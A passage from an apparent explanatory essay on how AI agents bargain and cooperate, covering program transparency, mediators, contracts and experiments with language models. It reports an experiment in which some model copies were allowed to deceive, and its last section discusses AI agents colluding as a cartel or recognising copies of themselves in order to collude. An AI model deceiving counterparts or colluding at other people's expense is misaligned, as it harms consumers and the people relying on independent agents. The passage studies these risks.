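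Agents may not need complete information about each other to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight simple programs partial information about their opponents. Each program cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced an opponent it would cooperate with. With the required confidence set at 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program they faced. When it removed 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it as higher-earning programs became more common.

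For programs that required only 50% confidence, the information had to remove 7% or 14% of the uncertainty, depending on its type. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an unproved assumption about how long certain proofs must be. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

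### Revealing a secret only to a partner that has committed

Proving one's strength can expose a weakness. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong, or which of two places is its weak point. An inspection would reveal both. Country 1 would gain from a surprise attack on the weak point but lose more than that by attacking the wrong place, so it won't attack without knowing which place is weak.

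Suppose Country 2 would win a war over a prize worth 1 with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that Country 2 is strong. An offer of 0.1, which only a weak Country 2 would accept, gives Country 1 an average payoff of 0.74, while an offer of 0.7, which either type would accept, gives it 0.3. As in the earlier take-it-or-leave-it example, Country 1 therefore makes the lower offer and accepts a 20% risk of war.

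A strong Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but Country 1 would then offer only 0.7, which is what Country 2 expects from war anyway. Country 1 would also learn from the inspectors where to attack. So Country 2 refuses the inspection, and the unravelling that led used-car sellers to reveal everything doesn't happen.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each country hands its decisions to a device that can read the other country's device. Country 2's device allows the inspection only if Country 1's device has committed not to exploit the weak point and to give a strong Country 2, say, 0.75. If Country 2 is strong, Country 1 gets 0.25 instead of the 0.1 it would expect from war, and Country 2 gets 0.75 instead of 0.7.

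They prove that such devices can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. These include outcomes with no wasteful fighting. The punishment works partly because the others withhold their secrets from any player that breaks the agreement. A device that disclosed everything unconditionally would leave the punishing player open to exploitation.

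The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that agents will find it. DiGiovanni and Clifton also say that current systems lack these abilities, and present the result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve.

### Racing to commit

The ability to make binding promises can itself cause fights. In an earlier example, two agents each committed to accept no less than 0.55 of a prize worth 1, and fought because neither could back down. Programs that respond to one another can avoid such fights. In an example from *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an essay on conflict between advanced AIs, A's program demands everything if it can prove that B's program would give in. Otherwise it accepts nothing below half, and fights if they disagree.

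Two agents that both use this program can split the prize evenly, because neither will accept less than half. But if B has committed to demanding 60%, they fight. So the outcome depends on what the agents commit to before they know each other's programs.

Agents may race to commit first during that earlier period. The essay suggests that A could defend itself by closing the channel through which it would learn of B's commitments. An early demand by B then can't influence A, so B has less reason to make one. But B may close its channel too, and both may then commit to incompatible demands. An agent that refuses to communicate so that it can't be pressured therefore takes on a greater risk of an accidental fight.

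Clifton suggests fallback procedures, in which two agents with incompatible commitments move to a second round of bargaining instead of fighting. But this can make agents more willing to commit in the first place. In the 0.55 example, committing was the better choice if the other agent was less than 50% likely to commit. If a fallback gave each agent 0.42 instead of the 0.4 from a fight, that threshold would rise to 62.5%. Each clash would do less damage, but there could be more of them, so a good fallback has to reduce the damage without encouraging larger demands.

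Another proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal. Developers would train the AI to respond to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against something its overseers value. An opponent could then gain as much by making the harmless threat, and carrying it out would do little harm.

### A mediator that withholds information

Agents that can't read each other's programs might use a mediator. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, show that a mediator can reduce conflict by collecting private messages and passing on only part of what it learns, even if it knows nothing in advance and can't enforce anything.

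In an example that fits their model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. War shrinks the prize to 0.7. A strong side takes the whole 0.7 from a weak one, while two sides of the same type get 0.35 each. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's type expects (0.7 + 0.35)/2 = 0.525 from war, so it won't accept an even split of 0.5.

Suppose the two sides tell each other their types. Two weak sides split the prize evenly, but a weak side that faces a strong one has to concede 0.7 of it, so a weak side would like to pretend to be strong. The only way to keep it honest is to make that claim risky by having two sides that both claim to be strong sometimes fight. In the best truthful arrangement, such pairs fight 80% of the time, and the overall risk of war is 20%.

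A mediator can reduce what a side loses by being honest about its strength. When one side says it is strong and the other says it is weak, the mediator recommends a 0.7 to 0.3 split 62.5% of the time and an even split otherwise. When both say they are strong, it recommends an even split half the time and otherwise quits, which leads to war. A strong side that is offered an even split therefore can't tell whether its opponent is weak. It puts the chance at about 43%, which makes fighting worth exactly 0.5, the same as the offer, so it has no reason to refuse.

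| | Direct talk | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of war if both are strong | 80% | 50% |
| Risk of war if one or both are weak | 0% | 0% |
| Overall risk of war | 20% | 12.5% |

Weak sides admit their weakness more readily because the strong side won't always find out. An arbitrator that could impose its settlements would do no better than this mediator. Hörner and colleagues find that mediation works better than direct talk when conflict is very destructive or uncertainty about strength is large. The mediator must keep the messages confidential and must actually be willing to quit. Other researchers found no advantage for mediation in a similar model where the sides were unsure of each other's losses from war instead of each other's strength.

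The method did not work as well with people. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) compared direct messages with a computer mediator that followed the theoretically best strategy. Participants were more honest with the mediator, especially about being weak, but they did not make peace more often.

One reason is that the arrangement has no margin for error. In the example above, the strong side is exactly indifferent between fighting and accepting an even split. If just a few weak sides pretend to be strong, a strong side offered an even split is more likely to be facing a weak opponent, so it should fight. Casella and colleagues also found that many of the participants' departures from the best strategy reduced their own payoffs very little but caused much more conflict. AI agents might follow such a strategy more precisely than people, but this experiment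 can't show whether they would.

### Contracts and mediators for language models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making language models cooperate. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where each player is tempted to exploit the others. They told every model to maximise its own points.

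In the contract version, each agent proposed payments that depended on the players' actions. The agents voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player got 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. A contract that made a lone defector pay the cooperator 2 would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player did. Defecting against a cooperator would earn 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector would earn 2 instead of 0.

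In this experiment, unlike in Hörner and colleagues' model, players could let the mediator choose their moves. Everyone knew its plan in advance. For example, it might cooperate for everyone if all the players delegated to it, but defect for those who had delegated if anyone refused.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates. In the last column, models that earned more became more common over time.

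| Condition | Mixed group of models | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their recent actions shown | 32% | – |
| New partners, with a fuller history shown | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

One good proposal was often enough, because the agents could usually recognise it and vote for it. Contracts did better than mediators in the mixed group mainly because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model didn't consistently delegate to the mediator. Selection removed most of that difference.

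The results for new partners suggest that making claims checkable doesn't help much if agents respond badly to reliable information. Agents with accurate records of their partners' past actions cooperated much less than agents with a contract, and fuller records did slightly worse than shorter ones. Agents even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

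Contracts can also be needlessly complicated. In a Stag Hunt, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and the small Qwen model, although a one-word message was usually enough in Madmoun and Lahlou's pilot study.

Tewolde and colleagues did not include a version with ordinary messages, so the gap between 7% and 80% doesn't show how much better contracts are than talk. Part of the gain could come from discussing proposals. The software also carried out every contract perfectly, so the agents never had to judge whether one would be carried out.

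### Language models that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They asked models whether each of 239 existing strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced all the names with meaningless ones.

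That is accurate enough to be useful but leaves room for exploitation. If half of all programs cooperate and half defect, and a model classifies each kind correctly 88% of the time, 12% of the programs it trusts will defect. The test also did not include programs designed to mislead a reader, which a hostile agent might write.

In a second experiment, copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other, and revised them over ten rounds. Before each revision, a copy could read its opponent's previous program, and the new programs could read each other's code when they ran. Some copies aimed only to maximise their payoff, some aimed to do so without deception, and some could deceive.

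The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated which types of agent would spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either honest or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents that only maximised their payoff took over.

It's unclear how much the readable code contributed. The agents' programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when agents relied more on the results of earlier rounds. The researchers also didn't test a version in which agents could exchange messages but not code. A better experiment would have the same models play a single-round game under four conditions: in silence, with messages, with readable programs and with enforceable contracts.

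### The same devices in a cartel

Anything that makes a truce binding can also make a cartel binding. Cartel members face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in their experiments as a model of collusion. Their results therefore imply that agents may collude more easily when they know more about each other. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that their mechanisms could help agents cooperate at other people's expense.

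A cartel with a binding contract doesn't need the repeated dealings that usually hold cartels together. The three sellers in the earlier example split a profit of 300. A contract that took more than 200 from anyone who undercut the others would make cheating unprofitable even if the market opened only once. The contract could also penalise informers, and a regulator's reward for confessing would then have to cover that penalty. Human cartels lack this protection because courts won't enforce a price-fixing agreement, but a program that holds the members' money might.

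The identical-text program, which cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own, could favour collusion. Copies of one model with the same instructions could pass this test once they had proved that they were copies, while rivals from different developers would fail it. The simplest device would then work better for agents that may already find it easy to collude than for those most likely to fight.

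Duclaux and colleagues suggest limiting what agents can learn about one another where people rely on them to act independently. The same limits would make honest truces harder, but a company can choose something between full transparency and none by running the scheduler, holding the deposits and reading the contracts itself. Even Hörner and colleagues' mediator needs to keep secrets only from the two sides in the dispute, so the company that owns the server can know them.
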